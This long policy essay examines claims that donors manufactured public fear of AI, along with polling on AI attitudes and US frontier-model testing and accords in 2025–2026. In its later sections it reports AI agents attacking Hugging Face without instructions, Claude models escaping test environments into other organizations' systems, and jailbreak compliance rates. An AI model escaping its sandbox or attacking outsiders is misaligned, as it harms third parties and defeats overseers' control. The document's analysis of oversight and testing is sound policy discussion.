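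The part about governance fits some of the groups. Techdirt's *2024*, an article by the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, lists several of their proposals, including a 20-year halt to the development of advanced AI and a ban on publishing the weights of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order.

The link to "woke AI" is much weaker. People who campaign against bias in AI are often effective altruism's harshest critics. AlgorithmWatch, a European group that studies discrimination by automated systems, complained in a 2025 position paper that a focus on human extinction directs attention to "imagined catastrophes" and away from immediate harms. Biden's order gave both groups something they wanted, which may be why outsiders saw them as one movement. Google's images of George Washington resulted from its own poor tuning of its product,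 not from instructions in the order.

In the same episode, Sacks conceded that there was "some nonzero risk" of a superintelligence beyond human control and said he thought about it "all the time". He guessed that China might have a 30 percent chance of winning the AI race and that an existential disaster was probably much less likely. This is a reasonable position. He was complaining that donors had exaggerated the danger, not that they had invented it.

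In his November post, Sacks also cited the poll figures he would repeat at Davos, which put optimism about AI at 83 percent in China and 39 percent in the United States. He took the gap as evidence that the donors' money had changed the American debate. But a few rich people could have paid for warnings, and Americans could be unusually wary of AI, without the payments having caused the wariness.

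### Where the billion dollars comes from

Sacks relied on Weiss-Blatt, who writes the newsletter *AI Panic* and has tracked this funding for years. In Techdirt in 2023, she calculated that effective altruist organizations had put half a billion dollars into work on existential risk from AI since 2014. She added up grants listed on the organizations' websites and in two public donation databases, leaving out those for work on privacy, fairness, disinformation and jobs. Most of the money came from Open Philanthropy. The rest came mainly from a fund backed by Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype engineer, a smaller grant fund within the movement, and the charitable arm of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, is now in prison for fraud.

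A year later her total was $1.6 billion, the figure that Sacks and his co-hosts discussed on the podcast. Spending had not tripled in a year. According to the endnotes to the 2024 article, she had added $665 million that the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the 2023 pause letter, had made by selling donated cryptocurrency. She also counted about $780 million from three of Open Philanthropy's grant categories, which leaves roughly $155 million from everyone else.

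The cryptocurrency gift is therefore about 40 percent of the total. It went to one organization, which could save most of it for later, and unspent money can't have made the public afraid of AI. Without the gift, the total at the end of 2024 was about $935 million. Another year of grants surely brought it above $1 billion by the time Sacks wrote his post, so his figure is a fair measure of donations but a poor measure of propaganda.

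Much of the money paid for work the public never sees. Roytburg noted that Open Philanthropy takes a more technical approach than groups that want a pause, and has funded alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend) at companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. The foundation also gave $55 million to start CSET, the Georgetown center that summarized Trump's AI Action Plan and publishes studies of Chinese technology and computer chips. Two of the three grant categories in Weiss-Blatt's count cover global catastrophes in general, or training people to work on them. She regards these as other names for funding the same AI groups, which is partly right, but including them means that her total covers courses and conferences as well as campaigns.

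Weiss-Blatt did find spending aimed at the public. Open Philanthropy gave about $7.5 million to Kurzgesagt, a very popular YouTube science channel, and $4.3 million to a smaller one, Rational Animations. Together these are less than 1 percent of the $1.6 billion, and most of Kurzgesagt's videos are about other subjects. In *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, Weiss-Blatt (2026) also reported that the Future of Life Institute gave $500,000 to the Center for Humane Technology for policy work and "messaging cohesion" among groups concerned with existential risk. The center's co-founder, Tristan Harris, has a leading role in a documentary about AI that opened in American cinemas in March 2026.

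Small donations can still fund work that gets a lot of attention. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to the risks of pandemics and nuclear war, and newspapers around the world reported it. Open Philanthropy had supplied over 90 percent of the center's funds, according to Weiss-Blatt. The statement is probably better evidence for Sacks's claim than the billion dollars.

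Weiss-Blatt also maps hundreds of organizations. She calls them an "inflated ecosystem", with the same people and funders behind many of the names, and concludes that the movement is top-down. Matthew Adelstein, a college student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that the reality is "more fragmented and less sinister". Weiss-Blatt's map includes university laboratories, nonprofits and blogs that share a vocabulary but do not necessarily coordinate.

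A common funder gives groups a reason to agree, or at least to keep quiet about disagreements. But these groups disagree about fundamental things. Some want to stop AI development, while others take jobs at the companies doing it. Members of Stop AI, one of the loudest groups, have chained shut the doors of OpenAI's offices. Weiss-Blatt herself describes the group as a small band of volunteers with hardly any money.

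Open Philanthropy told Roytburg that it thinks AI has "enormous potential" to speed up science and economic growth but also "poses some unprecedented risks", and said that leaders across the political spectrum share this view. It described its work as nonpartisan. Sacks had called Moskovitz a "hardcore leftist", and Moskovitz has given heavily to Democrats. But Weiss-Blatt, who had not yet learned of the cryptocurrency gift, wrote in a 2023 article that nearly 90 percent of the Future of Life Institute's funds came from Elon Musk. Musk spent the first months of 2025 working for Trump.

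### The 39 and 83 percent

The two percentages come from the survey firm Ipsos, which asked people in 32 countries in the spring of 2024 whether AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) publicized them widely. The question does not mention catastrophe, and a person might answer no because of deepfakes or an unhelpful customer service bot. Ipsos polls online, and its Chinese respondents are more urban, educated and prosperous than the general population, so the true Chinese figure may be lower.

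If the donors' money had caused the gap, Americans should stand out from people in other rich countries. They do not stand out by much:

| Country | More benefits than drawbacks, 2022 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 78% | 83% | +5 |
| Germany | 37% | 47% | +10 |
| Britain | 38% | 46% | +8 |
| France | 31% | 41% | +10 |
| Canada | 32% | 40% | +8 |
| United States | 35% | 39% | +4 |

The Dutch were slightly more skeptical than Americans in 2024, at 36 percent, according to Aragon Research's *Public Opinion on AI in 2025*. Britain has many groups that depend on these donors for funding, but the donors have spent far less in France, Germany and the Netherlands.

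The survey dates are a bigger problem for Sacks's claim. Ipsos did the interviews for the earlier column in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out and before the open letters of 2023. The gap between China and the United States was already 43 points then, and it was 44 after two years in which warnings about extinction reached the front pages.

His best evidence in the table is the last column, which shows that optimism grew by 4 points in the United States and by 8 to 10 in the other Western countries. Perhaps the warnings held American optimism back, but even if the donors caused that entire shortfall, it would explain 4 to 6 points of a 44-point gap, and a poll of about a thousand people can easily be off by 3 points. The comparison between countries is also imperfect, because a warning published in New York reaches readers in Toronto and London too.

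Pew Research Center found a similar pattern in 2025 when it asked people in 25 countries whether AI in daily life made them more concerned or more excited. Half of Americans were more concerned, as were half of Italians and nearly half of Australians. Effective altruist influence in the United States would not easily explain the concern in Italy. Sacks himself said at Davos in January 2026 that "in Western countries, the AI optimism is a lot lower", as Bove reported. He was right, and the pattern suggests a cause that Western countries share.

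That cause remains unclear. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists China, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore among the countries most optimistic about AI. Most of their economies have grown quickly within living memory, so people there may associate new technology with better lives. The Chinese government also promotes AI and controls the news about it. Wealth alone can't be the cause, since Singapore is one of the richest places in the world.

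### What Americans worry about

Adelstein also replied to Sacks that most people's fears, such as cheating, bias and job loss, are "not the ones the billionaires talk about". Polls mostly support him. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey in August 2025, 77 percent of Americans worried that people would use AI to stir up political chaos, and 71 percent that it would put too many people out of work permanently. In 2026 Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reported that job loss, cyberattacks and mass surveillance rank relatively high among the public's concerns. It also cited an NBC News poll in which voters' net opinion of AI (positive views minus negative ones) was worse than that of Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the deportation agency.

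Catastrophe ranks lower among Americans' worries about AI. When YouGov asked in mid-2025 about the possibility that AI would end the human race, 43 percent were at least somewhat concerned. That is a lot of people, but far fewer than worried about jobs, and people report more worry when a pollster raises a subject than when they name their own fears. If donors did spend a billion dollars to make Americans afraid of extinction, the money may have had limited effect.

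Hearing that AI might kill everyone may also make people quicker to believe that it will take their job, as Sacks could argue. But Americans had plenty of other reasons to worry about work by then, including the forecasts of AI companies' own chief executives, and Vance had found the subject serious enough to address in Paris.

For most of the period that Weiss-Blatt studied, the donors made little effort to reach the public. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that they had spent a decade on elite institutions and had only recently begun paying online influencers to warn ordinary people. Luke Muehlhauser, who works on AI grants at the foundation, wrote online as lukeprog that most concrete progress on the worst risks had come from people working behind the scenes for years, "not from splashy public communications". A grant-maker might say this to sound modest, but his account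 matches where the donors' money went.

Some evidence supports the claim. In Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch*, Weiss-Blatt wrote that safety groups test messages about extinction on people of different parties, ages, genders and levels of education. Political campaigns and advertisers do the same. The tests show that the groups wanted to persuade people, but polls are needed to find out whether they succeeded.

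The risk of extinction from AI reached a mass audience only in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had earlier worked at OpenAI, announced his resignation on X. His post passed 100 million views within days, according to Fortune (2026). A similar post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024, had drawn 6.1 million. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described a panic among millions of people who had just learned that leading researchers put the odds of catastrophe at 10 or 20 percent, or higher. If donors had already spread this fear across the country by November 2025, those odds would not have been new to so many people ten months later.

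### Concern outside the funded groups

Coxon drew a salary from an AI company rather than a grant. Moskovitz and Tallinn were early investors in Anthropic, as The Philadelphia Inquirer noted, so a determined critic could still connect him to the donors. Geoffrey Hinton is harder to connect to them. He left Google in 2023 to speak freely, and he puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 to 20 percent. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a statement urging the White House to slow their own companies down, according to Pirate Wires (2026), a publication very hostile to effective altruism. Many of the signatories stand to become rich if the companies keep growing.

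*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the largest survey of AI researchers on catastrophic AI risk. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. One question asked how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5 percent, meaning that half the respondents gave at least that figure. The average was about 16 percent, because a minority gave very high numbers. When the question specified that the cause would be people's inability to control AI, the median rose to 10 percent. One cause of a disaster can't be more likely than all its possible causes combined, so the answers are clearly rough guesses.

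Only about 15 percent of the people invited took part, and those who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, has also received money from Open Philanthropy, so Sacks could count it as part of the network. But the respondents were ordinary AI researchers, most of whom had no connection to the donors. About two thirds of them thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, though they also saw a small chance of disaster.

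Later surveys used different questions, so they can't show whether the 5 percent has changed. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), and 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The experts fell into two clusters, one that sees AI as a tool people can control and another that sees it as an agent they may be unable to control. Only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would all have reason to gain resources and avoid shutdown. The least worried experts tended to be the least familiar with such ideas. They may not have considered the arguments, or they may have found them silly and not spent time reading them.

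Experts are also much more hopeful about AI than the public is. Tech and Business' *Stanford AI Index finds widening gap between expert optimism and public concern* reports Pew figures in which 56 percent of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. Only 10 percent of Americans were more excited than concerned about AI in daily life. If the public had simply absorbed the fears of researchers in the donors' circle, one might expect experts to be gloomier than the public, since experts hear far more of those researchers' arguments.

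### The researchers who disagree

Some well-informed people think the risk is tiny. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute had specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events, debate threats to humanity for months. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3 percent among AI specialists and 0.38 percent among superforecasters. The debate hardly changed either group's mind. Open Philanthropy partly funded this work too, and its result has helped skeptics ever since.

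The superforecasters' main advantage is that they distrust dramatic stories, which usually serves them well. But they earned their records on questions that resolve within a year or two, such as elections and wars. It is hard to know how well their skill applies to a technology that does not exist yet.

Other skeptics doubt that companies can build a dangerous system with their current methods. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has long argued that language models lack the understanding of the physical world that real intelligence needs. In a survey of 475 people, mostly academics, published by the American AI society AAAI in March 2025, 76 percent thought that scaling up existing approaches was unlikely to produce general intelligence. After Coxon's resignation, the computer scientist Cal Newport wrote in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can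 Still Cause Harm* that Anthropic and OpenAI are "not able to create superintelligent AI". The speed of progress in 2026 makes this position harder to defend than it was at the time of the survey, though an AI that is brilliant at mathematics and programming might still be unable to run the world.

Princeton critics Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that probability estimates of existential risk are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from millions of houses, but there are no past AI extinctions to count and no accepted theory to calculate from. This is a strong objection to treating 5 percent as a measurement, and it applies equally to an official who treats the risk as close to zero.

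Researchers really do disagree about catastrophic AI risk, and their estimates differ by large factors. They disagree about whether current methods lead to superintelligence, whether developers could correct a system that went wrong, and whether anyone can sensibly estimate the risk. Donors have paid some of the people on one side, but they could not have paid the thousands of conference authors who, when asked for the probability of catastrophe, gave a number well above zero.

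### What concentrated money can do

Sacks had a better case about donors' influence on Washington than about their influence on the public. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for the first class of Horizon fellows, who went to work on technology policy in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks. A Politico report, *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, quoted a biosecurity researcher who thought lawmakers were being drawn to focus on existential risk because they kept hearing about it. The researcher complained that Washington had overlooked the work on whether the risk exists, and asked for anonymity to avoid losing funding.

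When one foundation supplies most of the money in a small field, a young researcher who doubts its priorities has good reason to be careful. Even without threatening anyone, a foundation that funds the projects it finds convincing will, over ten years, produce many experts on loss of control and fewer on subjects that interest it less. Their work may be excellent, but a senator who hears the same worry from five witnesses should know if they all have the same funder, because their testimony is then closer to one opinion than to five.

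Donor funding raises the same problem in journalism. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reported that Open Philanthropy is the largest donor to the Tarbell Center, which trains reporters to cover AI and places them in newsrooms. Tarbell also publishes Transformer, the newsletter in which safety groups praised the AI Action Plan. Readers should be able to see who paid for this reporting, though the funding does not make it false and reporters at other outlets can check most of it.

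Disclosure matters more as the sums grow. Coefficient Giving gave roughly $400 million to work on AI safety in 2025 and may give $1 billion in 2026, which could match the total Weiss-Blatt first counted across a decade of grants from many donors. Pirate Wires expects the stock market listings of OpenAI and Anthropic to free well over $100 billion that shareholders have pledged to charity, though much of it may go to other causes. More of the money for AI safety now goes to influencers and advertising. So the claim that donors are shaping public opinion could be truer in 2027 than it was when Sacks made it.

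The companies' side is spending heavily too, through the super PACs that Andreessen Horowitz and others set up. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Sacks had started his own by April 2026.

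## Government testing of frontier models from 2025 to 2026

While Sacks was saying that donors had manufactured public fear of AI, a small office in the Commerce Department was testing AI models for hacking and weapons skills. The office began under Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration kept it under a new name. Its history helps show whether officials acted as though the dangers were imaginary.

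### The AI Safety Institute

The Biden administration announced the AI Safety Institute in 2023 and placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards. The institute could not fine a company or stop a release, and it relied on voluntary agreements. It announced the first of these, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. *US removes ‘safety’ from AI Safety Institute*, a June 2025 news article, reported that the agreements let institute staff access new models and suggest improvements before release.

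In November 2024 the institute and its British counterpart published a joint test of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They examined its skill in biology, hacking, and software and AI development, and how well its safeguards worked. Its skill in AI development matters for loss of control because a takeoff requires AI that can do AI research. In early 2025 the institute released draft guidelines for managing the risk that people would use AI to make biological weapons or to cause more common harms, such as producing child sexual abuse material.

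The institute's budget was small by the industry's standards. Congress gave it about $10 million for 2024, roughly 7 percent of the computing cost of one training run at Biden's reporting threshold.

Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's director, left in February 2025, and Reuters reported that its staff would not join Vance's delegation in Paris. Reporters also described plans to dismiss hundreds of recent hires across NIST, though it is unclear how many the institute lost. In March, Wired reported that scientists who worked with the institute had received a new research agreement that no longer mentioned AI safety or fairness and prioritized reducing "ideological bias".

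### Lutnick's statement

Lutnick announced the new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), on 3 June 2025. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards".

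It is unclear which standards Lutnick meant. The institute's agreements were voluntary and its guidelines were drafts, so it had not limited anyone. He may have been thinking of Biden's reporting rule, which a different part of his department had administered and Trump had revoked in January. He also gave no example of censorship.

In his next sentence, Lutnick said CAISI would make sure that commercial systems "remain secure to our national security standards". The following day, Carvao (2025), writing for Harvard's Kennedy School, called the language "somewhat contradictory" because Lutnick promised both to enforce national security standards and to free innovators from them.

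The tasks listed below the statement were much less dramatic. CAISI would make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests of AI capabilities that might threaten national security. It would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Lutnick's own department was therefore treating misuse as a real danger seven weeks before the AI Action Plan gave CAISI similar instructions.

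The word "demonstrable" suits a testing office, which should spend its time on things it can measure, but it can also exclude a danger that nobody has yet seen in full, such as loss of control in 2025. The department asked CAISI to look for "covert, malicious behavior" only in adversaries' systems. By the summer of 2026, the best-known cases of AI systems attacking outsiders without instructions involved American models.

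Supporters of the institute were mostly relieved. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* included a statement from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, that welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) described a larger change, with more attention to the commercial potential of AI, but also reported that the office would still evaluate safety.

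CAISI's work that year supports ARI's reading, since it included ordinary safety testing of an American company's product. OpenAI said in September 2025 that CAISI's testers had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which uses a computer on a customer's behalf. Together the flaws could have let an attacker take over a session, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

CAISI gave much more publicity to its evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, released at the end of September. When testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request so that a model ignores its safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of clearly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. The gap is useful to know about, though anyone can download DeepSeek's models and remove the safeguards. Lutnick used the results to argue that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous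 and shortsighted". His argument depended on treating a chatbot's compliance with malicious requests as a security problem.

### Mythos and the White House

In April 2026 Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of them, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. Mythos could also develop exploits, which are methods of using a flaw to break into a system. Finding a flaw in well-tested software and working out how to exploit it had often taken skilled people weeks, and a model that does both saves attackers most of that time.

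The same skill helps defenders find and fix flaws in their own products. Anthropic therefore gave Mythos to about 50 companies instead of releasing it to everyone. Platformer reported in early May that the White House objected when Anthropic proposed raising the number to 120.

The objection is defensible on security grounds, because each additional company is another place from which a criminal or a foreign government might get access. But companies left out have to wait to find flaws in their own software, and other developers would probably match Mythos before long. Officials also objected that Anthropic might not have enough computing power to serve both the additional companies and the government, which Anthropic denied. This second objection suggests that officials wanted to use the model themselves as well as keep it from others. The National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic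 spying and protects military networks, was already using it to look for flaws in Microsoft products.

Meanwhile, the government was fighting Anthropic over military use of the company's models. According to Platformer, one group of officials was phasing those models out of federal agencies over six months while another was trying to get agencies access to Mythos.

On 5 May, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* described them as providing for pre-deployment evaluations and other research. Developers may hand over versions of their models with the safeguards weakened or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). With the safeguards off, testers can learn what an attacker could get from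 a model by jailbreaking or stealing it, whereas a test of the ordinary product mostly measures whether the model refuses.

CAISI had also renegotiated the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to suit the new administration's priorities. It now had agreements with five developers, compared with the two that the Safety Institute had announced under Biden. Chris Fall, CAISI's new director, described independent measurement in terms that Biden's officials could also have used, calling it "essential to understanding frontier AI and its national security implications".

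By then Sacks, who had been the most vocal opponent of safety rules, had left his post as AI adviser. The post was temporary, so his departure may have had nothing to do with the change in policy. He still opposed safety rules after leaving, as his attack on Anthropic that August showed.

### The executive order of 2 June

On 21 May, Trump canceled a ceremony to sign an order on voluntary testing because he disliked the text. Technology executives had been due at the Oval Office for the signing. PBS's *Trump signs executive order* quoted him as saying that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead".

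The draft executive order would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The order Trump signed on 2 June allows up to 30 days. Unlike the draft, it includes the secretary of commerce among the officials who must be consulted.

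The text, in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, places duties on agencies and none on developers:

| Step | Who acts | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Give priority to defending government computer systems, within 30 days | Military and civilian agencies | Required |
| Set up a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws, within 30 days | Treasury, with the NSA and Homeland Security | Required of agencies; companies may join |
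| Develop a classified test of hacking ability and a threshold, within 60 days | Treasury, the NSA and Homeland Security | Required |
| Decide which models cross the threshold | Director of the NSA | Required |
| Ask whether a model in development crosses it | Developer | Voluntary |
| Give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners | Developer | Voluntary |
| Choose those partners together with the government | Developer | Voluntary |

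A model above the threshold is a "covered frontier model". The 30 days come before a developer shares the model with its first outside partners, which may be well before its public release. Because the period is "up to" 30 days, a developer could offer a week.

Trump's order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Biden's order had required developers to share test results but not to obtain a license. Trump's order invites developers to hand over the model itself, so those that cooperate give the government more than Biden's order required, but they can also refuse and give it nothing.

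The threshold is also harder to examine, because only people with security clearances can see the test. Anyone could apply Biden's computing threshold, though it was a crude guide to danger. Trump's officials directly measure what they care about, which is better in principle.

The clearinghouse may be the most useful part of the order. When several AI systems scan the same popular program, they report many of the same flaws and some that aren't real, and the volunteers who maintain the program can't keep up with the reports. The clearinghouse is supposed to divide the scanning, confirm the flaws and decide which to fix first. The order also directs Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, perhaps including the covered models.

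*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a guide by the law firm Ropes & Gray, called the order "voluntary in form" but described considerable administrative machinery behind it. A developer that wants federal contracts may not feel free to decline. Later that month, the administration showed that it had other ways to apply pressure when it used an export control to restrict foreigners' access to Mythos.

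### From "hoax" to an accord

In July, AI agents from OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay citing the attack and calling for slower AI development. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of such agents "could be capable of taking over the entire internet". Altman agreed that slowing down was worth the drawbacks and asked the government to help with international coordination.

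Trump answered two days later in a series of posts. He called the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity a "HOAX" and said the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (ABC News, 2026). This went further than anything Sacks or Vance had said in 2025, since even Sacks had conceded some risk. Trump offered no evidence about AI but compared the warnings to the Russia investigation and his two impeachments, according to Stan's *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (2026).

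Fifteen days after those posts, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for all AI.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, set out its four layers:

- Controls inside the company to monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and to keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
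- An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
- An outside auditor or evaluator who checks them independently.
- An independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure problems get fixed.

The accord is two pages long and creates no legal duty. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, though the signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

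The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force, and Kratsios attended the meeting. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that each company is to form its safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by then. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quoted a Semafor report that still described the accord as nonbinding.

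The auditors will therefore arrive a month before the standards they are supposed to check. That may be harmless, since auditors need time to learn how a company works. But they have no deadline to finish, and each company will choose and pay its own auditor. Accountants who audit a client's books have the same conflict of interest, but they are restrained by public standards and legal penalties, and AI auditing has very little of either.

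### Why the policy changed

Officials may have changed their minds because of new evidence. If so, the policy should have changed soon after the evidence appeared and addressed the danger it revealed, and officials should have cited the evidence. Events in the spring of 2026 fit this explanation well. Anthropic previewed Mythos in April, the White House was objecting to its wider use by early May, and the June order is almost entirely about hacking. The White House's reason, given in its fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, was that "as AI capabilities increase, new cyber and national security considerations emerge". Vance said in September that hacking was the most obvious harmful use of frontier models so far, and added, "We have seen some of these models".

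Another possibility is that officials had accepted these dangers all along and acted on them when they became urgent. That would explain why the documents of 2025 contain similar warnings, and why officials kept dismissing the dangers they had dismissed before. Lutnick's department named hacking and biological and chemical weapons as risks in June 2025, and the Action Plan did the same in July. Under the plan, CAISI was also to test frontier models in partnership with their developers, so the May agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI could have come from it even if Anthropic had never built Mythos.

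But this explanation does not fit the White House's behavior well. The plan left developers free to decide whether to publish their models' weights, and it did not mention the president's staff opposing a company's choice of customers. If officials had fully expected a model like Mythos, they would presumably have had a procedure ready when one arrived. Instead, they spent May arguing about whether the government should get 14 or 90 days with a model.

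They could also have acted for political reasons. Data centers had become unpopular, including among Trump's own voters, and congressional elections were due in November. A politician responding to those pressures would want measures that voters could see and that burdened companies little, and the accord met both conditions. Trump signed it five weeks before the elections, seated with some of the country's most famous executives. Vance told reporters that day that the president wanted to respond to Americans' concerns without letting fear drive policy, according to IANS's *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance* (2026).

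Electoral politics is a poor explanation of the June order because few votes depend on a classified NSA test. It doesn't explain the December deadlines well either, since officials set them a month after the elections, though public distrust of AI had not ended with the vote.

The most likely account combines these explanations. Officials already accepted misuse risk on paper, Mythos made one part of it urgent, and public opinion probably helped produce the September ceremony. Evidence led officials to take hacking more seriously, but there is little sign that it changed what they thought about losing control of AI.

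### Whether anyone retracted a 2025 claim

No official appears to have publicly withdrawn a 2025 claim about risk. The June fact sheet still said that Trump had eliminated Biden's "overreaching and harmful AI policies", on the same page that announced early government access to frontier models. Kratsios again rejected global AI governance in February 2026, and Sacks again alleged regulatory capture in August.

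Vance came closest to a concession on the day of the accord, when he said that regulations "can actually make us safer" and "can be consistent with innovation" if they are careful and deliberate. This was more favorable to regulation than his Paris speech, but the two statements are compatible because in Paris he had attacked "excessive" regulation.

He was still complaining of "doomerism", and said that many Americans imagined Skynet, the computer network in the *Terminator* films that starts a nuclear war. He told them, "That's actually not gonna happen." In May 2025, when asked about AI getting out of control, he had said that he didn't know whether the government could pause. So his public position became more confident during a period when AI agents had begun attacking companies. Skynet is also a weak version of the concern, because the people who worry about loss of control mostly do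 not expect robots with guns, and the attack on Hugging Face did not require them.

Vance also continued to claim that AI companies wanted rules out of self-interest. Sunil (2026), in *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*, reported that Vance called their requests for regulation a "Trojan horse". In the same week, Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". These objections conflict, because Anthropic would not be asking for rules to make money if those rules would bankrupt it. Trump may have meant that the executives were foolish rather than cunning, but a chief executive's request for rules that could ruin his company is unusually good evidence that he believes his own warnings.

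### Misuse and loss of control

The June order covers only hacking. It omits biological and chemical weapons, which the Action Plan had listed, although CAISI can test for those under its agreements. It also does not mention systems that evade their developers. A test of hacking skill is still somewhat relevant to loss of control, because a system would probably need that skill to escape from the computers it runs on. But developers would also need to know whether a model would try to escape, which the test does not measure.

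The September accord goes further. Its promise to monitor alignment addresses loss of control, as does its clause on unintended hacking. That clause was an obvious response to accidents at AI companies. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organizations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar accidents.

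Trump therefore endorsed precautions against a danger that he had called a hoax two weeks earlier. The two positions are compatible if a model that breaks into a company's server is a product defect and a machine that destroys humanity is science fiction, as Vance seemed to believe when he blamed developers for "not actually being careful". But both have the same cause, a system that pursues a task in ways its makers did not intend. They differ mainly in how capable the system is, and the companies were improving their systems every few months.

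The accord has no rule for when the controls fail, and it sets no level of danger at which a company must stop training or delay a release. If an auditor reports that a model deceives its operators, the board is supposed to get the problem fixed, but the board also answers to shareholders who want the model on sale.

Vance wanted to rely on competition and existing product liability law before building "a massive new regulatory regime". Liability works well for ordinary defects. A carmaker that expects to pay for every faulty brake has a strong reason to make better brakes, without an agency telling it how. Liability works less well for catastrophes, because a company can't pay out more than it owns. If an accident would cost a trillion dollars and the developer could pay only a tenth of that, the developer stands to lose only a tenth of what the accident would cost. A lawsuit also comes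 after the accident, when permanent harm can't be undone.

He made a stronger case about hacking, arguing that "the best weapon against cyber offense is good cyber defense". When a company patches a flaw, no attacker can use it, including an AI system acting on its own. But an attacker needs only one opening, so defenders have to fix nearly everything, and organizations like local hospitals will be slow to install patches.

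### The worry about censorship

Some critics of government reviews fear the government more than the models. According to Platformer, they worry that the administration would block models whose answers it considered "woke", or use the threat of delay to extract other favors. The column compared this to how Brendan Carr, Trump's chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, has used his agency's power over broadcasters to pressure networks whose programs displeased the president.

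The administration had given people reasons to worry. Trump had already ordered agencies not to buy models with ideological biases, and the scientists working with the AI Safety Institute had been told to make bias a priority. The Pentagon had tried to label Anthropic a security risk after a contract dispute. In his September posts, Trump boasted that his administration had stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things, without saying what they were. If the president's judgment is the only safeguard, a company cannot know in advance what will offend him.

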